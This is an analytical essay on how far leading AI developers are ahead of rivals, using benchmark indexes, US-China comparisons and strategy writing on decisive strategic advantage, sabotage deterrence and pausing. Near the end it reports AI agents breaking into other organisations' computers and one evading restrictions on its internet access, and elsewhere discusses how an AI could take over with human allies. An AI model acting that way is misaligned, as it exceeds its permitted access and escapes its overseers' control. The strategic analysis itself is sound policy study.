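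A leader with cash can sometimes outbid its rivals for existing data centres instead of waiting for new ones to be built. The world's total stock of chips stays the same, but the leader gains computing power and a rival loses it, so the gap can widen within months. How much computing power the leader can get this way depends on the cloud companies, which may prefer several large customers to one that can dictate prices.

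## How far ahead the leading developers are

More chips and better software should both eventually widen the gap between the leader's models and everyone else's. Outsiders can measure that gap only on models that developers let them use. They can express it in months or in capability, and it can grow by one measure while shrinking by the other.

### Reading a lag off an index

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index works much like the scale of Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the best models of June 2026 score about 161.

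A follower's time lag is the time between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower's model matching it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scores 152.7, on 16 June 2026. The first American model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag is 210 days, or about seven months. The best American model scored 161.3 when GLM-5.2 was released, so the capability gap was 8.6 points.

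The result depends heavily on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

ECI scores are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7, which would put its lag anywhere from under two months to more than ten. The range of plausible lags is probably narrower, because the intervals of other recent models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that their scores share much of the error. Epoch AI also warns that the index overestimates what models can do when developers have optimised them for particular tests.

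If the leader's score rises by v points a month and the follower is τ months behind, the gap is about v × τ points. A four-month lag is therefore a gap of 5 points when the leader gains 15 points a year, and 10 points when it gains 30. Scores have risen fairly steadily while computing power grew exponentially, so a fixed gap in points corresponds roughly to a fixed ratio of computing power. If a 5-point gap corresponds to 4 times as much computing power, a 10-point gap corresponds to 16 times as much.

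The lag can shrink while the gap grows. In *On Kimi K3* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot's new model was about six months behind the best closed models in July 2026, which he described as "less months than before, but the months are denser now". If a follower cuts its lag from eight months to six while the leader speeds up from 1 point a month to 1.5, the gap rises from 8 points to 9.

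A lag also describes only the levels the follower has already reached. Z.ai took seven months to match Gemini 3 Pro with GLM-5.2, and it may need more or less time to match the best model of June.

### The lead among the top companies

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. The 17 held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

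Epoch AI counted models rather than companies, which can make the race look closer than it is, because a company's new model can replace its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. On the scores published with the count, OpenAI also seems to have led from December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026, with four successive models.

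OpenAI's lead varied a good deal over those months. In February 2026, its GPT-5.3 Codex was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same day. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro launched 5 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, but 47 days later Fable 5 was only 0.3 points behind it. Using a slightly different version of the scores, the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by a point. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of lead. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress amounts to less than 2 points, well within the error of a single score.

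Google was further behind. Its best model in mid-June, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 155.1, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed on 5 February, so one of the richest companies in the world was more than four months behind. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that on 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and claimed first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The four-month lag evidently didn't put the lead out of reach, though the two indexes use different tests, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much ground Google made up.

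Artificial Analysis's rankings cover more of 2026. In January, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as nearly level. The June and July standings below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and the September standings come from TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

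| 2026 | Leader | Best model from another company | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Claude Fable 5, 64.9 | GPT-5.5, about 60 | About 5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5, 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | 2 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | GPT-6 Astra, 61 | 5 |
| A week later | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 each | | 0 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 (October score) | 6 |

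The September lead disappeared without any change to either model. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within a week, dropping a test that models had nearly mastered, adding harder ones, and raising the share of private tests from 20% to 45%. Revisions can also widen a gap. Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 2 points in July and by 4 points on the September version. The margins in the table are therefore only roughly comparable, and the last one may also mix scores from two versions of the index.

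Models with tied scores can also differ in cost. On the September version, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. If those prices reflect what the companies pay to run the models, OpenAI could have run more than twice as many automated researchers of equal ability for the same money.

Fable 5.2's lead is also uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 69.9% on a programming test where Astra scored 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%, but Carbon is still ahead on a test of business workflows. The largest difference is on a simulated two-armed robot, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%. These comparisons use GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November as well, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may have been smaller by the end of the month.

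### Open and closed models

The lag of open-weight models shows roughly how far behind a newcomer with enough chips would start. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the ECI. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

An extra month is too small a change to establish a trend, and the two figures in points come from different versions of the index. The first analysis compared its 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but that gap is only 3 points on the scores Epoch AI published in 2026.

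Followers' models may also have become good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. A follower that stays the same distance behind the leader can therefore start to earn real money, which it can spend on chips.

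China's lag can be shorter than the open-weight lag, although people often treat the two as the same because many of the best open models are Chinese. Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored slightly higher than the open GLM-5.2 and came out four weeks earlier, so its lag was about six months, compared with seven for GLM-5.2.

### American and Chinese developers

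Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That analysis seems to end around December 2025.

More recent estimates mostly fall in the same range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and judged it roughly level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading models. The two models also have nearly equal ECI scores, at 149.7 and 150.0. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI sees the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. The article also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

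Hacking ability has had the most careful study. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The model did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

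But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps, and it draws no conclusions about other abilities.

AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares models on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores as 32.2% for Kimi and 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi did so in none. On a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi got to step 17 on average and the American models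 to step 28.5. A lag of several months can thus be the difference between sometimes and never at the hardest tasks. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't see all of this ability.)

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. That estimate is within AISI's range and comes from different tests, so it isn't evidence that the lag grew over the summer.

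The longest recent estimate of the gap is also the least well supported. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that export controls and defences against distillation might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. This projection is conditional, has no stated method, and starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open models in general. The article also presents Epoch AI's figure for hacking as a difference in overall intelligence.

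Other measurements seem to show that China has almost caught up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on LiveBench, a set of general tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a gap of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

The gap between models' scores can shrink because of the test itself. On the S-shaped curve behind the scale of Ho and colleagues, a model one unit more capable than another might score 73% on a hard test where the other scores 50%. On a test three units easier, the same two models would score 98% and 95%. Scores on a fixed test therefore converge as all models improve, even if their capabilities don't. DeepSeek may also have made real progress, but we can't tell how much from the percentages.

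Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, thinks much of the talk about China catching up confuses resources such as electricity and graduates with capable models. She reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. DeepSeek is only eight months behind despite having so few people, which suggests that following takes far fewer resources than leading.

A leader also has to stay ahead of whichever follower is currently best. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese company stalls, another may still keep China's lag short.

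### Models that outsiders can't measure

All these figures leave out models that a developer uses but hasn't released, and in 2026 several of the strongest were in this category for a while.

- Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April. Epoch AI considers it a major advance in building software attacks, but it has no ECI score. The public got a related model, Fable 5, in June, about two months later.
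- In July, OpenAI was testing a model more capable than its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. The company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September, so OpenAI had a better model than its customers did for at least six weeks.
- In May, Google DeepMind had an unreleased system called AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI's table lists without an overall score.
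- In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In tests it had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If the version announced in December was as good as the one released in April, OpenAI was nearly four months further ahead than its customers could tell.

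Safeguards can also make a released model look weaker than it is. Fable 5 shares its base model with the restricted Mythos 5, but it passes many requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5 in one of those subjects may therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

Unreleased models make the real lag differ from the lag between released models only if some companies hold models back longer than others. Suppose a follower's released model is six months behind the leader's. If each company has an internal model three months ahead of its released one, the real lag is still six months. If the follower releases each model as soon as it is ready and the leader doesn't, the real lag is nine months. Among the top American companies, whose released models are often only a few weeks apart, even a small difference in how long they hold models back could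 reverse the order.

### Would a runaway lead show up?

How often the lead changes is a poor test of a runaway lead by itself, because a company could stay in first place for years by a tiny margin. Stronger evidence would be one company's successive models beating the best rival's by a larger margin each time on a fixed set of tests. That could happen even if the rival stayed the same number of months behind, if progress sped up enough.

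The ECI doesn't show that kind of acceleration. Its best score rose 11.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. The rate since late 2024 is 14 points a year, and the small difference could easily be noise. OpenAI's margin over Anthropic grew from 0.3 points in February to 5 in April, but Anthropic had nearly closed it seven weeks later, and Google recovered from a lag of over four months. Through the middle of 2026, the public record is fairly strong evidence against a runaway lead for any one company.

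Fable 5.2's six-point lead in November is weak evidence that Anthropic is pulling away, because Anthropic led by about five points in June but only two in July. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's next model widened the lead before any rival caught up.

The case for a widening gap is stronger for the top American companies as a group. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, 4 points behind the leader, Opus 5, at 61. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, 18 points behind Fable 5.2 at 65. Some of the increase comes from harder tests introduced in between, on which Opus 5 fell from 61 to 51. The rest could be real, although LiveBench results suggest the opposite. To find out, someone would have to run the July and November models on the same version of the index.

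A sudden speedup would be easy to see if the companies released their models. At 14 points a year, a seven-week lag means a gap of about 2 points, and at ten times that pace the gap would be 19 points. But a company that sped up that much could keep its new models for its own research, and the public indexes would still include only its old ones.

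## When a lead becomes dominance, and what rivals can do

A leader that keeps its best models to itself has an advantage from them only until its rivals catch up. To judge whether that gives the leader enough time, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between competing technology projects. If the leader's takeoff ends before the runner-up's begins, the leader has no equal for a while.

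He took typical lags from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First | Runner-up's lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
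| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

The runner-up was about 26 months behind on average, but the gap was at most four months in three of the races and at least three years in the other three.

A three-day takeoff would end before any of the six runners-up started, since the shortest lag was a month. In a one-year takeoff, three would start before the leader finished, and the other three at least two years after it had finished. In a thirty-year takeoff, all six would start before the leader finished, because a runner-up five years behind would start when the leader was a sixth of the way through.

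All six technologies needed factories and test sites. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be more like AI. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers knew the main methods in the early 1970s, and academics found them in 1976 and 1978. So a government can keep such an idea secret for several years, though Britain didn't gain dominance from this one.

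A rival that starts its takeoff before the leader finishes can still lose. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months short of the nine-month point, while one seven weeks behind is well into the last three months. Models have recently kept first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, and Chinese models have trailed by about seven months. A takeoff like this could therefore leave the leader's American rivals in contention and its Chinese rivals far behind.

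Bostrom also doubted that imitation would always let a follower keep up. A follower may be unable to use the leader's methods once they depend on technology it doesn't have, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the slipstream of the riders ahead. And a project run mostly by AI would have few disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how one actor might disarm all the others, expects language models to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent. The essay calls this a slow takeoff and therefore considers a decisive advantage less likely. Bostrom would class a takeoff of that length as moderate, which leaves the outcome open.

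### Dominance without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave a chance of at least 30% that one project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. Kokotajlo gave this estimate while accepting Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people conclude from the same prediction that no project could dominate, because others would always be only slightly behind.

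Kokotajlo began by imagining wars between countries from different years. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, someone 400 points stronger wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of change would take between about four months and three years.

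Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. It can use everything others publish as well as its own secrets, so it only needs more secrets than anyone else has. He thought investors or a parent company could support it for about five years while it sold nothing. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

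The stock of secrets would have to be large, though. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 equally useful improvements a year, and one project makes 100 more and keeps them secret. After three years, its 300 secrets are worth about four months of everyone else's work, the shortest lead that Kokotajlo considered sufficient. To get three years ahead after five years of secrecy, it would need to make 600 a year. So the project has to make a substantial fraction of the number of improvements that others publish, but it doesn't have to match them. That is easier when the other leading companies publish very little, as they do now.

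Christiano objected, much as Hanson had, that a secretive project gives up revenue. If a project started with a tenth of all spending on AI and its budget stayed fixed while everyone else's spending quadrupled each year, its share would be below 1% after two years. Kokotajlo partly accepted this but suggested that a government could tax the whole AI industry and give the money to one secretive project, whose budget would then grow with the economy.

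Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's historical examples are countries, while his conclusion is about AI projects. A company thirty years ahead of the world would still be only one company, in a country whose ships and power stations were no more advanced than those of other countries.

Readers also disagreed about stolen technology. One doubted that a follower could learn to use stolen code as skilfully as its owner within a few months. Another expected automated testing to speed up this learning along with everything else. A third pointed out that when a new type of battleship appeared, every country with the necessary shipyards switched to it and the race started again. In AI, the equivalent of the shipyards would be chips.

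Kokotajlo later decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. He still believed that gradual progress *could* lead to a decisive advantage, but he now saw a strong force working against it whenever many projects take part in the takeoff. As with the two cars from the village, a time lag shrinks when everyone speeds up at the same time. If a project is a year ahead and everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the followers cover that year's worth of research in about five weeks. The lag stays at a year only if each project has to wait for its own AI to speed it up.

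### The conquest of the Americas

In the discussion of Katja Grace's guide to Bostrom's book, one reader gave the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Cortés and a few hundred men with superior technology defeated an empire of millions. Pizarro later did the same to another empire, so the first victory wasn't a fluke.

Others replied that the Spaniards had a lot of help. They brought diseases to which they were immune and the local people weren't, they took leaders hostage, and many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo thought the rebels made the example more relevant to AI, because an AI could find human allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice.

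This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would have to fight all of humanity at once. But it also makes the conquests weak evidence for the power of technology alone, since the few hundred men might have failed without allies and smallpox.

Spain also had no close rival in Mexico or Peru. The Aztecs and Incas were far more than seven months behind in making steel and guns, and they couldn't have copied Spain's ships from a stolen plan. In Europe, where other countries had similar weapons, Spain won nothing comparable. Kokotajlo's own history fits this pattern, since he thought that any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't stood in the way.

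### Is there a decisive level of AI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a level of AI that would give its first owner power over everyone below it. People who want their country to win a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence) often seem to imagine such a level. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A decisive advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, and a follower could prevent it by staying close behind.

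Suppose the leader must be 15 levels ahead to dominate, and the follower is three months behind. If the leader gains one level a month, it is only three levels ahead. If it speeds up to five levels a month and the follower stays three months behind, the lead grows to 15 levels. So their argument is strong while progress is steady but much weaker during an intelligence explosion. They recognise this, and leave open whether AI could keep finding more efficient algorithms fast enough to create such a lead.

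According to historical research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, AI advances are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast anyone can make them. The leading project could design a much better drone in a week but still need years to build a million of them.

Whether the leader's level or its distance from the follower matters more probably depends on the target. An attack on software meets defences that the follower's own AI can improve, so a follower slightly behind should be hard to overwhelm. But training a better model doesn't make a nuclear submarine already at sea any quieter. If AI became able to find every submarine, a follower one level behind might be nearly as exposed as one with no AI.

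Any country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can probably deter a would-be ruler. To overcome that deterrent, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the attacker would have to stop the other side's leaders from ordering retaliation, destroy their weapons first, or make the retaliation bearable. The essay's sequel, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers how AI-assisted research could produce systems that locate submarines and mobile launchers, guide missiles precisely enough to kill fewer people, and shoot down whatever the victim still launches.

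Systems for destroying submarines and intercepting warheads would have to work extremely well. Suppose a country has ten submarines and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. If one survives and launches 80 warheads, a defence that stops 90% of them still lets eight through.

The sequel also predicts that a successful first strike would depend on satellites and other large infrastructure in space, which takes time to build and which rivals can watch going up. A seven-month software lead could easily run out before the satellites were in place. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country's mere impression that a rival can find its weapons could be dangerous, because fear of losing them gives it a reason to use them early.

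### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thought it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or could have obtained one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated a hard line of this sort. It could also have used its bombs to bargain for a strong world government.

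The Americans tried a version of the second course in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, they would have given up their monopoly and an international agency would have controlled uranium and nuclear technology. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted in the United Nations.

In the discussion below Katja Grace's guide, one reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and then quickly made more. Another thought this unlikely, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe. The disagreement can't be settled, but it shows how hard it is, even decades later, to tell whether an advantage was decisive or just very large.

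American leaders also didn't want such a war. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive attack in the early Cold War. Eisenhower objected that there wouldn't be enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. The essay therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly be willing to use it. A weapon that kills almost everyone could be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy.

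The episode is good evidence that a monopoly on a terrible weapon doesn't automatically lead to world rule, but weaker evidence about an AI that acts for itself. Bostrom pointed out that states rarely gamble everything for a chance at much more, and that an AI might. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could later do the same to the other twenty-five, so all hundred have some reason to keep the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals wouldn't have this problem.

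### Alliances among followers

Companies or countries that fall behind can pool their research. Kokotajlo was sceptical of this, because he thought AI progress depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, which is harder to organise across an alliance than trade in goods. He added that a successful alliance is itself another project that could gain a decisive advantage.

Christiano expected the alliance to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which people buy and use one another's technology. Anyone who refused to take part would fall behind.

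Kokotajlo replied that a leader could take part without giving anything back. It could buy or steal what the allies develop while hiding its own work, and it would keep secrets more easily than they would. If each organisation has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any month, an alliance of ten that share everything has about an 18% chance that at least one member leaks. The allies could exclude the leader only by restricting their own trade and concentrating their secrets in fewer hands.

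Kokotajlo also noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always gang up on the first, but normally don't. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about distance, that balance would be enough to stop any one alliance from dominating.

Alliances between countries also need trust. Bostrom recounts that when Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

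### Sabotage as deterrence

A follower that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises an influential argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will do this. If a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, each will fear for its survival and launch cyberattacks on the rival's AI data centres, or even bomb them and the power stations that supply them. If everyone expects such sabotage, nobody gains by racing ahead. In 2025 the three called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

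One successful attack on the leading AI company's main data centres could plausibly put it behind its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no AI developer can currently prevent a missile strike by a well-resourced state, and that a strike would stop work in a data centre almost immediately. On Sytsma's figures, a replacement takes more than a year to build, which is longer than any major developer currently lags behind the leader.

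But the attacker would have to know when to act. An AI that has just become much better at AI research may look like any other program in a data centre, which would make it harder to recognise than a missile launch. In Bostrom's one-year takeoff, the fastest stretch lasts three months. If a rival needs two months to notice it and a third to prepare an attack, the attack comes too late. A rival that understands this has a reason to attack earlier, with less evidence.

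A rival government's decision whether to attack would also depend on how it weighs foreign domination against nuclear war. Suppose it believes that the leader's project has a 20% chance of ending in foreign domination, and that bombing the project has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. An attack that was certain to stop the project would then make sense to a government that considers foreign domination more than half as bad as nuclear war. Governments may well differ on this, and the leader would have to guess its rivals' views correctly.

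In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar assumptions but see them mainly as a reason not to race. They argue that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. The American belief that superintelligence would be decisive then also gives China a reason to attack, so persuading Washington to race on those grounds makes the race more dangerous.

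Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think carefully designed deterrence might still help as an alternative to a race. It would probably have to rest on evidence that both sides can check, such as the number of chips in a data centre, rather than on one side's suspicions about the other's software. It also applies only between states, because companies such as Google and OpenAI can't threaten each other with military force.

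### When governments step in

A company's own government may be a greater obstacle to its dominance than its competitors are. Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. Governments could watch the few richest projects fairly easily, but small secret ones would be much harder to find. One reader of Katja Grace's guide thought this gave governments an unfortunate incentive to run their own projects, because beating small teams may be easier than banning them.

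A company could try to hide its plans from the government. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an AI laboratory with a secret swarm of drones that is useful only while the state doesn't know about it. A government, by contrast, can reveal a weapon, as countries do with nuclear arsenals, and get its way by threats.

Government action can make the gap smaller or larger. If the United States forced its leading company to license its methods, the other American companies would catch up. If it merged the leading companies, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts it will in some form, they would stop duplicating each other's work, and the combined project might pull away from China. The merger would also make the race between countries more dangerous.

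### How long can a leader afford to wait?

A leader can also shrink the gap by choosing to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat in 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused other work with its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

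These pauses made little difference to the race. Two weeks of progress amount to about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, too little to measure reliably. OpenAI also used most of the affected chips for other models in August and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A longer pause would be riskier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use made-up scores to show how supporters of racing see the choice. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the other side does. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the risk of catastrophe, but racing is still better for each country.

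Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only because it doesn't trust the other. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war, and a mutual race is worth 1. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections that raise this probability could end the race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma inspections alone would achieve nothing.

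Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that how much democracies can slow AI development will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slow down by more than that lead, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

In the simplest case, slowing down can give the leader as much extra time for safety work as the length of its lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of China, and both sides have been advancing at the same pace. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up in seven months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in fourteen months, during which the Americans make seven months' worth of progress. Either way, the Americans gain seven extra months for safety work.

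They might have more or less time than that. Chinese developers that learn from American models would probably slow down too if no new ones appeared. But growing computing power could let them catch up sooner, as in Gan's model.

Qian, writing on the ChinaTalk website, replies that nobody says how large a lead is enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States needed tighter export controls and stronger defences against distillation so that it would have room to slow down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

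Qian thinks anxiety explains this better than evidence does. People who worry that China is about to catch up often point to its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. They also mention prominent researchers who have gone home, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If such evidence reassures no one, she argues, "get ahead first" can serve as a permanent argument against slowing down.

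The answer to her question may depend on what the extra time is for. A seven-month lead is more than enough if the necessary safety tests take three months, but if they take two years, the United States would need a far longer lead than it has, or an agreement with China. Amodei's essay also calls for global cooperation, but he wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible in the meantime. A larger lead would give American companies longer to pause, but it would also give China more reason to fear the decisive advantage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to prevent by force.
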